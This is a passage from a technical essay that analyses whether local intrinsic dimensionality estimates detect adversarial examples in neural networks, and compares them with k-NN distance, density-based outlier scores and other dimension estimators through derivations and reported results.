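On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of attacks at κ = 0 but 40% at κ = 40, even with matched training. The CIFAR-10 AUC at κ = 0 agrees with the original experiment, but the MNIST AUC is ten points lower than Ma and colleagues' 99.24%, so small differences between the MNIST results deserve little weight.

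Extra dimensions do not explain the decline, because a high-confidence example lies deeper inside the region that the network misclassifies, and that region has just as many dimensions there. Distance in pixel space predicts a rise, since higher confidence usually requires a larger perturbation, which should raise the estimate. Displacement within the network predicts a decline. In the softmax illustration, an output inside the wrong cluster would have ten neighbours at a distance of 0.01 and ten at 1.4, for an estimate of 0.40, slightly below that of an ordinary image.

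At the layer before the softmax, the class scores have no upper limit, so an attack can also push an image past the wrong cluster. For example, if two clusters of ten images are 10 units apart, images in the same cluster are about 1 unit from each other, and k = 20, an ordinary image gets an estimate of 0.97. An adversarial image gets 4.9 when it is 4 units from the wrong cluster and 6 from the right one, 0.87 when it is inside the wrong cluster, and 2.9 when it is 10 units beyond the wrong cluster. The estimate should therefore fall as confidence increases and then rise again.

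The MNIST results show this pattern, with AUC lowest at κ = 30 and recovering at κ = 40, but the CIFAR-10 results level off without recovering. Overshooting would also explain why Ma and colleagues detected BIM-b so easily, even though BIM-b goes far past the boundary. This remains an inference, because Lu and colleagues report how well the detectors worked but not the estimates.

Mixed training used five times as many examples, covering every confidence level, but the detector's AUC for the optimisation attack on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0 fell from 99.05% to 84.18%. A logistic regression assigns a single weight to each layer's estimate, so it cannot learn to treat both high and low estimates as signs of an attack. If attacks raise a layer's estimate at one confidence level and lower it at another, no single weight will suit both.

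Displacement does not explain everything that Lu and colleagues found. They also tested EAD, an attack that limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes as well as their Euclidean length. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the AUC for EAD was either 82.22% or 93.85%, depending on the rule for choosing the final image from its successful candidates. If displacement were the whole explanation, both figures should have been close to the 99.05% for the optimisation attack, because an attack that stops just past the boundary should put its output between two clusters whichever rule it uses.

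*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also reports adversarial inputs that an LID detector scores as normal, so adversarial examples do not always have high estimates.

### Examples made for another network

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which allows a further test. If detection depends on where an image is displaced to inside the target network, images that fail to fool that network should mostly look ordinary to the detector.

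Lu and colleagues made examples on different networks and ran the detectors from the earlier experiment on them. Detection rates were low. For the optimisation attack, they ranged from 26% to 39% on MNIST and from 1% to 18% on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues conclude that LID has limited ability to characterise transferable examples.

But at κ = 0, the target network still classified 96% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it is hardly a failure that the detector flagged only 1% of them. Lu and colleagues report how many images the network classified correctly with and without the detector, which is enough to calculate separate detection rates for the images that fooled the network and those that didn't.

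| CIFAR-10, κ = 40 | Optimisation attack | EAD (elastic-net rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred images that fooled the network | 16% | 31% |
| Detection rate among those that fooled it | 38% | 37% |
| Detection rate among those that did not | 14% | 17% |
| Detection rate for direct attacks | 40% | 41% |

The detector caught nearly the same share of successful transferred attacks as of direct attacks. It flagged unsuccessful transferred attacks less than half as often as successful ones, although both came from the same attack method at the same confidence. Distance in pixel space cannot easily explain this difference. The other two accounts can, because an image that fools the target network is in that network's adversarial region and has usually moved away from the activations of its own class.

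The MNIST results are less clear. At κ = 0, the detector flagged 26% of the transferred images that the network still classified correctly. At κ = 20, it flagged 37% of the correctly classified images and 32% of the misclassified ones. Perturbations on MNIST are much larger, averaging 4.21 for the optimisation attack in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Some layers of the MNIST network may therefore respond to the change in the image whether or not it changes the classification.

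Chen and Wu also found transferred attacks harder to detect. With two classes, the AUC for LID was between 57% and 79% for transferred attacks, compared with 82% to 97% for direct attacks. Their test also included transferred examples that had not fooled the target network, and they acknowledge that weaker attacks may simply be harder to detect.

### Newer and larger networks

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer method on CLIP and similar models. For a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, the AUC for LID was between 99.3% and 100% on five image collections. One of these was ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With batches of 128, nearly nine in ten ImageNet images would have had no other image of their class in the batch, so tight clusters like those in the softmax illustration cannot explain the ImageNet result. With k = 100, the neighbourhood included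 most of the batch, and the estimate probably reflected how far the image was from ordinary images in general.

Results varied more for ALBEF, a model with extra layers that combine image and text. Against an attack on the combined representation, the AUC was 99.96% on CIFAR-10 and 78.77% on ImageNet. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues trained and tested their detectors only on clean and adversarial inputs, without noisy controls, so a high AUC could mean that LID detects any change to the image, including harmless ones.

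*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports much lower figures for a CLIP model with a transformer encoder, under attacks that took the detector into account. The AUC for LID, averaged over three kinds of attack, was 65.6% on CIFAR-10 and 64.8% on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. These results, like those for high-confidence attacks, show that adversarial examples do not have to lie where the estimate is high.

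For language models, the result can depend on whether each point represents a word or a whole prompt. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that estimates for individual words did not separate adversarial prompts from harmless ones, but estimates for whole prompts did, averaging 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones.

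The best evidence for extra dimensions comes from speech. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) studied two 12-layer models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. They took 918 recordings and made several altered versions of each, adding adversarial perturbations, Gaussian noise, background babble or a second speaker. For each type of alteration, they pooled the models' representations of short stretches of sound and looked for each point's neighbours only within its own pool.

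An adversarial point therefore had other adversarial points as neighbours, which never happened in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Distance from clean speech cannot directly raise the estimate in this design, because the neighbours have moved away from it too. But the estimate can still rise if the altered data vary in extra directions.

The two attacks raised WavLM's average estimate by 12.4 and 11.3 when the perturbation was as strong as the speech and k was fixed at 50. Babble raised it by 3.0 and a second speaker by 4.9. When the perturbation was a hundredth as large as the speech, the attacks raised the estimate by about 2 and the other alterations by about 0.8. Gaussian noise is a weaker control at the highest perturbation level, because the procedure could reduce the noise to match the attack but could not amplify it.

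These increases may reflect real extra dimensions, since each recording received its own perturbation and the perturbations may vary in directions that clean speech does not. They could also come from more uneven spacing between points. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues caution that a higher estimate does not directly measure the dimension of the whole manifold. Babble and a second speaker also raised the estimates, so extra dimensions, if they are the cause, are not unique to attacks.

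The difference between adversarial and harmless alterations was clearest in the early layers, whereas Ma and colleagues found it in the last ones. The two experiments used different networks, data and sources of neighbours, so we cannot tell which of these changed where the difference appeared.

For each kind of alteration, weaker versions generally produced lower estimates and lower word error rates in the models. But when two kinds were equally strong, the one that raised the estimate more did not always cause more errors. With k chosen separately for each condition, adding a second speaker as loud as the first raised WavLM's estimate by 4.6 and its word error rate by 100 percentage points. The attack designed to distort the last layer's representation as much as possible raised the estimate by 16.0 and the error rate by 94 points.

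## Whether the detectors reduce to density or nearest-neighbour-distance tests

If an adversarial input gets a high estimate because the attack has moved its activations away from ordinary ones, a simpler detector might also catch it by measuring the distance from its activations to the nearest ordinary ones, or the density of ordinary activations around them. In some common situations, an LID estimate ranks inputs in the same order as one of these tests, although it is neither a distance nor a density.

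### The estimate depends on ratios of distances

If we multiply every activation at a layer by ten, all distances at that layer, including the k-NN distance, grow tenfold. Kernel density also changes unless we widen the kernel by the same factor. The LID estimate stays the same because it uses only ratios of distances, and for the same reason it doesn't change when data become evenly sparser. Multiplying only one unit's activations by ten would usually change the LID estimate, since the distances would no longer grow in proportion.

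Neither the mean distance to the neighbours nor the k-NN distance determines the estimate. Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7, while neighbours at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 have the same mean distance, 2.5, but give 8.5. Neighbours at 2.8, 3.2, 3.6 and 4 have the same k-NN distance as the first set, 4, but give 5.8. Of the two sets with equal means, the one with the higher estimate has the shorter k-NN distance (2.8 against 4), so a k-NN distance test would rank those two inputs in the opposite order.

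Ma and colleagues illustrate the same point with a picture of one ordinary and one adversarial example. Both have 50 neighbours, a mean neighbour distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92, but their LID estimates are 1.53 and 4.36. The k-NN distance is not one of the matched measures. If each example's neighbour distances follow a power law whose exponent m is its LID estimate, the mean distance is m/(m+1) times the k-NN distance R, so R is about 0.31 for the ordinary example and 0.23 for the adversarial one. A k-NN distance test would therefore tell the two apart, but it would flag the ordinary example as unusual because its neighbours extend further. The picture shows that LID can differ when density measures agree, but it is not evidence of how often this happens with real attacks.

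Some papers do not clearly separate LID from distance or density. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* describes LID as the average distance between a point and its neighbours, and elsewhere as an estimate of density, but it gives the usual LID formula. Unlike an average distance, the result of that formula does not change when the data are rescaled.

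LID is closely related to density. A density estimate counts the points within one radius, while LID depends on how fast that count rises as the radius grows. A detector could therefore recover much of what LID measures from density estimates at two radii, but not from an estimate at only one.

### When the tests rank inputs alike

For an input at height h above a flat, evenly filled manifold, the growth rate at R is m(1 + h²/s²). Since R² = h² + s², this equals

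$$m\,\frac{R^2}{s^2}$$

If the data are equally dense everywhere, s is the same for every input, and the growth rate is a constant times R². Ranking inputs by LID then gives the same order as ranking them by k-NN distance, apart from sampling noise. An LID detector would be a nearest-neighbour-distance test in this case, even though its formula does not depend on scale.

Where the density varies, the two rankings can differ. Suppose an ordinary input lies on the manifold in a sparse region where s is 3, and a displaced input lies 1 unit above a denser region where s is 1. Their k-NN distances are 3 and 1.41, so a distance test flags the ordinary input. Their growth rates are m and 2m, so LID flags the displaced one. Unlike a plain distance test, LID measures height in units of the local spacing between data points.

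LID can also agree with a density test. For a standard normal distribution in m dimensions, the Laplacian of the density divided by the density is ρ² − m at distance ρ from the centre. By the small-ball expansion, the growth rate at radius r is then approximately

$$m+\frac{r^2(\rho^2-m)}{m+2}$$

The density falls as ρ rises, so at a fixed small radius, the inputs with the highest growth rates are exactly the ones that have the lowest density and lie farthest from the centre.

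This no longer holds if the data are more spread out along some axes than others. A common score for such data is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the displacement along each axis by the standard deviation of the data along that axis. Its square is the sum of $x_j^2/\sigma_j^2$, where $x_j$ is the displacement along axis j and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation. The log-density depends only on this sum, but the Laplacian term in the growth rate is

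$$\frac{\Delta p}{p}=\sum_j\left(\frac{x_j^2}{\sigma_j^4}-\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

A displacement of 3 along an axis with standard deviation 1 adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance and 9 to the Laplacian term. A displacement of 1 along an axis with standard deviation 0.5 adds 4 to the squared distance and 16 to the Laplacian term. The first displacement is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance and by density, but the second gives a higher LID. LID therefore gives extra weight to directions in which ordinary data hardly vary, as long as the ball is small compared with the narrowest spread. An attack that pushes an input off the manifold moves it in these directions.

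### Outlier scores that use LID

Outlier researchers were comparing LID with density before anyone applied LID to adversarial examples. The standard method for finding outliers in data of varying density is the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. A simplified version divides the input's k-NN distance by that of each neighbour and averages the ratios. Ordinary inputs score about 1, even in sparse regions, and isolated ones score higher.

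von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015), in *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, replaced the density in LOF with LID. They start from the fact that LOF's density at an input approximates F(R)/R, the average probability per unit of radius. Writing g for the growth rate at R, the definition g = R·F′(R)/F(R) gives

$$\frac{F(R)}{R}=\frac{F'(R)}{g}$$

They substitute the right-hand side into LOF for the input and for each neighbour, and then drop the F′ terms. This leaves a score called IDOS, which multiplies the input's LID estimate by the average of 1/LID over a set N of neighbours:

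$$\mathrm{IDOS}(q)=\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(q)\times\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{p\in N}\frac{1}{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(p)}$$

IDOS gives an input a score of 1 if its LID matches its neighbours' and 2 if its LID is twice theirs. With n data points, F(R) is about k/n, so F′(R) is about gk/(nR). Dropping F′ therefore removes the k-NN distance R from the score, which makes IDOS different from LOF. The stated reason for dropping F′ is that density varies more than LID within a cluster of ordinary points, and this variation makes an outlier harder to pick out.

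They also explain why outliers have high LID. In a test with three lines, two planes and scattered noise points in three-dimensional space, most noise points had much higher estimates than points on the lines and planes. They attribute this to the many ordinary points at similar distances from each noise point. They published this off-manifold explanation three years before Ma and colleagues argued that adversarial regions have extra dimensions.

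Raw LID can also serve as an outlier score without comparison to neighbours. *Class LID&lt;O&gt;*, a documentation page for the data-mining library ELKI, describes such a detector and credits it to Houle, Schubert and Zimek, who studied the correlation between LID and outlierness in 2018.

Anderberg and colleagues kept the density ratio and used LID to correct it. The simplified LOF compares distances, but density depends on distance raised to the power of the local dimension. If an input's k-NN distance is 1.1 times its neighbours', the density around it is lower by a factor of 1.2 in two dimensions and 6.7 in twenty. Their score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's estimated LID:

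$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\left(\frac{R(q)}{R(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(o)}$$

DAO is a density test that uses LID to convert distances into densities. In its formula, N_k(q) is the set of k nearest neighbours of the input q. Setting every exponent to 1 gives the simplified LOF, which therefore treats all data as one-dimensional. The LID of q does not appear in the formula, so a high LID at q is not itself evidence that q is an outlier.

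Anderberg and colleagues derive DAO as an estimate of how the density near the input compares with the density around points drawn from a shrinking ball around it. Their theorem assumes that every other point close enough to the input has a positive LID. This assumption fails for an input off a clean manifold, because there is no data immediately around it. In practice, DAO still gives such an input a high score, because the input's neighbours are much closer to each other than to the input.

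For an input above a flat, evenly filled manifold, each neighbour has a k-NN distance of about s and an LID of m. The simplified LOF is then R/s, IDOS is (R/s)² and DAO is (R/s)ᵐ. The table gives all the scores for five inputs, using the growth rate at R in place of the LID estimate. The first four rows are for a manifold of dimension 10.

| Input | k-NN distance | LID | Simplified LOF | IDOS | DAO |
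|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the manifold, s = 1 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 unit above it, s = 1 | 1.41 | 20 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 32 |
| On the manifold, s = 3 | 3.00 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 unit above it, s = 3 | 3.16 | 11.1 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.7 |
| On a 20-dimensional manifold, s = 1 | 1.00 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The simplified LOF, IDOS and DAO rank these inputs identically. Raw LID cannot distinguish an ordinary input on a 20-dimensional manifold from one displaced from a 10-dimensional manifold, and the k-NN distance is second highest for an ordinary input in a sparse region. Ma and colleagues' detector uses raw LID, so in this setting it matches a local density test only when all ordinary inputs lie on manifolds of about the same dimension.

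### Results on outlier benchmarks

von Brünken and colleagues compared IDOS with LOF and two detectors designed for high-dimensional data. SOD looks for outliers in subsets of the dimensions, and FastABOD uses the angles between a point and pairs of others. The four data sets had between 612 and 107,756 dimensions, with outliers that the researchers had built themselves.

One dataset contained photographs of 1,000 objects, each from 72 angles, and the outliers were photographs of the same objects in very different light. LID estimates were typically below 5 for the ordinary photographs and between 10 and 20 for the outliers. Despite this gap, IDOS was only about as good as LOF, and FastABOD did better. A large difference in LID therefore does not show that other tests would miss the outliers.

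IDOS did best where the LID ranges overlapped. On a set of music recordings, it beat all three rivals when each estimate used 300 neighbours, but with 100 to 200 it was no better than LOF. On a set of product reviews, it also did best with large neighbourhoods, and only SOD had a comparable AUC. The ordinary points in that set were weighted averages of two reviews by the same person, and the outliers were weighted averages of two reviews by different people. Each outlier therefore lay on the straight line between two people's reviews, much as an adversarial image that barely succeeds can lie between two classes at a network's output.

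The largest set contained 106,701 news items. IDOS reached an AUC of 99.67% using 5,000 neighbours, and 581 of its 720 highest-scoring items were among the 720 true outliers. LOF's AUC was also fairly high, but far fewer of its top 720 were outliers. When outliers are rare, a detector can have a high AUC and still rank many ordinary items above them. Here, just 1% of the ordinary items would be about 1,060 items, more than all the outliers combined.

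von Brünken and colleagues recommend estimating LID from less than 5% of the data, and from fewer neighbours than there are points in a typical cluster. Ma and colleagues' small batches broke both rules. The 2015 paper also warns that estimates from fewer than 100 distances can vary unacceptably, and smooths them by averaging over neighbourhoods of several sizes.

Anderberg and colleagues tested DAO on 480 synthetic data sets. Each had two clusters of 800 points in a 32-dimensional space, drawn from normal distributions. One cluster always had 8 dimensions, and the other had between 2 and 32. They labelled a point as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance from its cluster's centre was in the top 5% expected for the cluster's distribution. Every outlier was therefore in the tail of its own cluster but still within the cluster's subspace. The experiment tests whether a score can find sparse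 regions in data of mixed dimension, but not whether it can detect points that lie off a manifold.

When both clusters had 8 dimensions, DAO, LOF, the simplified LOF and the plain k-NN distance did equally well. As the difference in dimension grew, DAO held steady and the others got worse. The k-NN distance declined most, losing on average almost one percentage point of AUC relative to DAO for each dimension of difference.

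The k-NN distance does badly here because it partly measures dimension. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a unit square, the 20th neighbour of the centre is about 0.025 away. With the same number of points spread evenly through a ten-dimensional unit cube, it is about 0.49 away, although neither centre is an outlier. Anderberg and colleagues point out that a single distance threshold therefore flags points from high-dimensional regions as outliers more readily. In their data, if every point in the higher-dimensional cluster ranked above every point in the other, the AUC would be only 75%, even with a perfect ranking inside each cluster.

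A detector based on k-NN distance can thus flag an input because of the dimension of the data around it, and an LID detector can flag an input because it is far from the data. If both detectors flag the same input, their agreement does not show whether dimension or distance is responsible.

They also tested 393 real data sets, with 2 to 649 features and 50 to 515,129 points. DAO had the best average rank by AUC, and its lead over the next method, LOF, was highly significant. The lead is harder to interpret for two reasons. First, 350 of the data sets came from one collection, built to contain fixed proportions of outliers. Second, each method used its best k between 5 and 100, but DAO also had a separate neighbourhood size for its LID estimates, with twelve possible values. If DAO used the best of those too, it had more chances to fit each data set.

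If DAO does better because it accounts for dimension, its lead should be largest where LID varies most within a data set. Its lead did tend to be larger there, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between DAO's lead and the spread of log-LID was 0.34 against the simplified LOF, 0.23 against LOF and 0.14 against the k-NN distance. Even in the first comparison, the spread accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the lead. DAO also tended to lead by more when neighbouring points had less similar LID estimates, with correlations of similar size. Anderberg and colleagues acknowledge that the k-NN distance can still be the better choice for data with many outliers that are simply far from everything else.

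### Keeping every ratio

Averaging the log-ratios into one number discards information about how the neighbours are spaced. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, proposed a method called multiLID that keeps them separate. For each layer, it gives the classifier a list of k numbers,

$$v_i=-\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k},\qquad i=1,\dots,k$$

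The average of this list is 1 divided by the LID estimate, so a classifier given the whole list has all the information in LID. With 10 neighbours and 8 layers, multiLID gives 80 numbers where LID gives 8. The last number in each layer's list is always zero, so only 72 can vary.

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the log distance ratios 1.39, 0.69, 0.29 and 0. Neighbours at 1.22, 1.22, 4 and 4 give 1.18, 1.18, 0 and 0. Both sets have an LID estimate of 1.7, but the first is evenly spaced and the second has two near neighbours and two far ones. At the output of a classifier, the second pattern could come from an input with some neighbours in its own class and the rest in another. multiLID distinguishes the two patterns because it keeps the individual ratios instead of averaging them.

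Lorenz and colleagues report that multiLID beats earlier detectors by a significant margin on several networks and data sets, with almost perfect F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial with the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. If the gain comes from using the log-ratios separately, it is evidence that the detector relies on something other than dimension. Under an exact power law, the likelihood of the neighbour distances depends on the dimension m only through the sum of the log-ratios, so the individual ratios add only noise. They can help a detector only if the distances around adversarial or ordinary inputs depart from a power law, for example because of a gap, a second cluster or an empty ball around the input.

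The choice of classifier could also explain the gain. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that robust detection needs both the separate ratios and a non-linear classifier, whereas Ma and colleagues used logistic regression. A non-linear classifier should help even with ordinary LID estimates, at least on the attacks of mixed confidence that logistic regression handled badly in Lu and colleagues' tests. Measuring the contribution of the separate ratios requires comparing them with averaged estimates under the same non-linear classifier.

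The later work on generated images also suggests that the list of ratios is a general description of an input's surroundings. The researchers pass each image through a network with random, untrained weights, compute multiLID from its activations, and train a random forest on the results. They report that the classifier separates real from generated images and can also identify which generator made an image, using about 1,600 training images per class. MultiLID did not work well when applied directly to pixels. The classifier can use any consistent difference in the spacing of neighbours, so its success does not show whether generated images have higher dimension, or even whether their LID estimates are higher or lower.

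Like LID, multiLID does not change if we rescale all the distances. It discards only their overall scale, since we can recover all k distances from R and the list of values $v_i$ using $r_i=R\,e^{-v_i}$.

### What LID adds to the k-NN distance

When the data around an input follow an exact power law, the k-NN distance R and the LID estimate at that input are statistically independent across random samples of the data. Given R, the other k − 1 neighbours are independent draws from inside the ball of radius R, and each lies within distance uR of the input with probability $u^m$. This probability does not depend on R, so neither does the distribution of the distance ratios used to compute the estimate. The two measures can be correlated across inputs only because the inputs differ in dimension, density or distance from the data.

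The two also differ greatly in precision. The number of points expected inside the ball varies by about 1/√k in relative terms, and R is proportional to the m-th root of that number, so the relative error of R is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m\sqrt{k}}$$

With m = 10 and k = 20, the k-NN distance has a relative error of 2.2%, compared with 22% for the LID estimate. If the data are evenly spaced, the k-NN distance therefore detects displacement much better. Suppose an attack moves inputs off the manifold by half of s. The k-NN distance rises by 12%, about five times its error, while the average LID estimate rises from 10 to about 13, little more than its error. Under a normal approximation, the AUC would be above 99.9% for the k-NN distance but only about 80% for LID.

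The k-NN distance loses this advantage if the spacing between data points varies much from place to place. If s has a standard deviation of 9% across inputs, the AUC of the k-NN distance also falls to about 80%, and with any more variation LID does better. But this assumes that all ordinary inputs have the same true LID, which is not the case in real data. In Amsaleg and colleagues' MNIST estimates, the standard deviation of LID was 43% of the mean. With that much natural variation, LID's AUC in this example falls to about 66%, and s would have to vary by about 19% for the k-NN distance to do as badly. Which test is better therefore depends on whether ordinary inputs differ more in their spacing or in their LID.

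Using LID and k-NN distance together should usually work better than using either alone, and comparing DAO with the simplified LOF tests this fairly directly. The two scores use the same k-NN distances and differ only in the LID exponent, so DAO's better results on both synthetic and real data are good evidence that LID adds information to k-NN distances for outlier detection. However, DAO uses the LID of the neighbours, so the comparison does not test whether the input's own LID, which Ma and colleagues use, adds anything once its k-NN distance is known.

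Ma and colleagues' main comparison does not test it either. LID beat kernel density in all fifteen cases, which is evidence that LID does more than reproduce a fixed-width kernel density estimate. But that estimate does not adjust to the local spacing of the data. A score that does, such as LOF, would be a more demanding comparison, because LOF and LID both respond to the ratio R/s when an input lies off the manifold.

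A direct test would compute the k-NN distance, LID and multiLID from the same neighbours at the same layers, then train the same non-linear classifier on each of three feature sets. The first set would contain only the logarithm of the k-NN distance, the second would add the LID estimate, and the third would replace that estimate with multiLID's full list of ratios. If the second classifier did no better than the first, LID would be redundant for the attacks tested. If the third did much better than the second, the useful signal would be in how the neighbours are spaced, which a single dimension estimate cannot describe. The test would also need noisy controls, like those Ma and colleagues used.

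## What other dimension estimators report for the same inputs

If an estimate of 20 means that the data vary in 20 directions, estimators that do not rely on neighbour distances should also give about 20 for the same input. We can calculate what they would give for an input at height h above a flat, evenly filled 10-dimensional surface, where h equals s, the radius of the input's neighbourhood along the surface. The growth rate for this input is 20, although the surface has only 10 dimensions.

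### Angles between neighbours

From a point on a line, all other data lie in one of two opposite directions. From a point inside a cloud with many dimensions, the directions to any two neighbours are usually close to perpendicular. Thordsen and Schubert (2020), in *ABID*, based an estimator on this difference. For two random directions in m dimensions, the cosine C of the angle between them averages zero and its square averages 1/m. Their estimate is therefore

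$$\mathrm{ABID}=\frac{1}{\text{mean of } C^2}$$

where the mean covers all pairs of neighbours, including each neighbour paired with itself.

For an input above the surface, the directions to all the neighbours share a component that points down to the surface. In ten dimensions, half of the neighbours lie beyond 93% of s, so it is a fair approximation to put them all at the rim. If the directions to two neighbours along the surface have cosine c, the input's directions to them have cosine $(h^2+s^2c)/(h^2+s^2)$. With many neighbours, the estimate is then

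$$\mathrm{ABID}=\frac{(1+a)^2}{a^2+1/m},\qquad a=\frac{h^2}{s^2}$$

At h = s this gives 3.6, or 3.1 if we spread the neighbours evenly instead of putting them at the rim. As the input rises from the surface, the estimate increases from m to a maximum of m + 1 at h = s/√m, then falls towards 1. It cannot go higher because the directions from the input span only m + 1 dimensions, and Thordsen and Schubert prove that the estimate cannot exceed the dimension of that span.

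In one example, an outlying point in two-dimensional data has a neighbour-distance estimate of about 9.78, because the distances to its neighbours are all similar. Its angle-based estimate is about 1.18, because the neighbours lie in a narrow cone. Neither estimate equals the true dimension of two, but the angle-based estimate could not be that low if the data really varied in ten or twenty directions.

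An estimator that uses angles can still give a high estimate. Thordsen and Schubert also considered 1 divided by the variance of C, which equals ABID when C averages zero. At h = s this version would give 40, and it rises without limit as the input moves away. They rejected it for this reason, arguing that 1 is a more appropriate estimate when the data are concentrated in a single distant area.

*Local Angles and Dimension Estimation from Data on Manifolds* (Díaz, Quiroz and Velasco, 2018) averages the squared difference between each angle and a right angle, then chooses the dimension whose theoretical value is closest to this average. At h = s with neighbours at the rim, the average is about 0.32, which corresponds to four dimensions. The proof that the method finds the right dimension assumes that the input is on the manifold, so the proof does not apply here.

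ABID pairs each neighbour with itself, which noticeably lowers the estimate when there are few neighbours. At k = 20, an ordinary input on a 10-dimensional surface gets about 6.9 and the raised input gets about 3.2. An estimate below 10 is therefore evidence of displacement only if it is also below the estimates for ordinary inputs at the same k.

The average cosine between different neighbours may be a more useful measure of height. Thordsen and Schubert suggest that a value far above zero marks a point remote from its neighbours. When the neighbours are at the rim, the average is h²/R², so multiplying the growth rate by 1 minus the average cosine gives m. In the example, this is 20 × 0.5 = 10. For an input on a real 20-dimensional surface, the average cosine would be about zero, so the product would stay near 20.

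The average cosine can also detect small displacements. With 20 neighbours in ten dimensions, it varies by about 0.023 by chance. At h = 0.3s it is 0.083, or 3.6 times that variation, while the growth rate rises by only 9%, less than half of its sampling error. But ordinary inputs also have a positive average cosine if they are noisy or have more data on one side, so a detector would still need to compare the suspicious input with ordinary ones.

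### Principal components

Local PCA counts the axes along which the neighbours vary. It usually measures their spread around their own average, in which case the input's height above their plane has no effect. The neighbours lie in a 10-dimensional plane and vary equally along ten axes, so PCA gives 10.

Measuring the spread around the input instead adds an axis perpendicular to the surface. The mean squared distance is h² along that axis and s²/10 along each of the others. At h = s, the mean squared distance along every axis is more than 5% of the largest, so the count is 11. When h exceeds about 1.4s, the ten axes along the surface fall below that threshold and the count drops to 1.

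Binnie and colleagues describe several other rules for deciding which axes count, and warn that the result can be very sensitive to the threshold. One rule is based on a large gap between successive variances. If PCA measures spread around the input, the variance at h = s drops tenfold after the perpendicular axis, so this rule could give 1 where the 5% rule gives 11.

PCA also needs more neighbours than Ma and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Binnie and colleagues point out that N points fit in a flat space of N − 1 dimensions. With k = 20, ordinary PCA cannot give an estimate above 19, even if the data vary in hundreds of directions. Testing for a real increase from 10 to 20 would require many more neighbours, preferably from a sample large enough to keep the neighbourhood small.

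### Smoothing the data with noise

LIDL, the method by Tempczyk and colleagues that estimates dimension by adding Gaussian noise to the data, can give high estimates off the manifold. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and ϱ the density of the noisy data at the input. Noise along an evenly filled flat surface does not change the density, so only noise in the D − m perpendicular directions matters. Therefore

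$$\varrho\;\propto\;\sigma^{-(D-m)}\,e^{-h^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The method takes the slope of ln ϱ against ln σ and adds D:

$$D+\frac{d\ln\varrho}{d\ln\sigma}=m+\frac{h^2}{\sigma^2}$$

On the surface this gives m. At height h above the surface it gives m + h²/σ², which also grows with the square of the height, like the neighbour-distance growth rate, m + mh²/s². The two are equal when σ = s/√m, so the example again gives 20 with σ = 0.32s. LIDL fits the slope from at least two noise levels. With σ and 1.05σ, which Tempczyk and colleagues used for some of their calculations, the estimate exceeds m by about 0.95h²/σ².

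The estimate exceeds D when the noise level σ is less than h/√(D − m). For an image with D = 784 pixels, m = 10 and h = 1, this happens when σ is below 0.036.

Smoothing estimates and neighbour-distance estimates agree because they measure almost the same thing. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) shows that replacing the Gaussian noise with noise spread uniformly through a ball makes ϱ proportional to the probability in a ball of radius r, divided by $r^D$. Adding D to the slope then gives exactly the growth rate of that probability. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of real dimensions.

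The table gives exact values for five inputs. In the columns for angles and input-centred PCA, all the neighbours are at the rim, and smoothing uses σ = s/√10.

| Input | Growth rate | Angles (ABID) | PCA around the neighbours' average | PCA around the input | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a 10-dimensional surface | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.32s above it | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
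| s above it | 20 | 3.6 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 3s above it | 100 | 1.2 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| On a 20-dimensional surface | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Smoothing also gives similar estimates for an input above the data and an input in a gap in the data. The estimate is 10 for an input 3σ above the middle of a filled line, and 10.8 for an input 3σ past the end of data that evenly fill half of a line.

Noise in the reference data matters here too. Tempczyk and colleagues suggest making σ at least ten times the standard deviation of any noise the user wants to ignore. This works well in low dimensions, but with D = 784 and m = 10, that ratio still leaves an excess of about 15 at a typical noisy data point because each of the many perpendicular directions contributes a little.

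### Estimates from a trained diffusion model

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found a way to compute the slope from a single diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. Such a model estimates the score, S, which is the gradient of ln ϱ and points towards denser data. If the model adds noise without rescaling the image, their estimate, called FLIPD, is

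$$\mathrm{FLIPD}=D+\sigma^2\left(\operatorname{tr}\nabla S+\lVert S\rVert^2\right)$$

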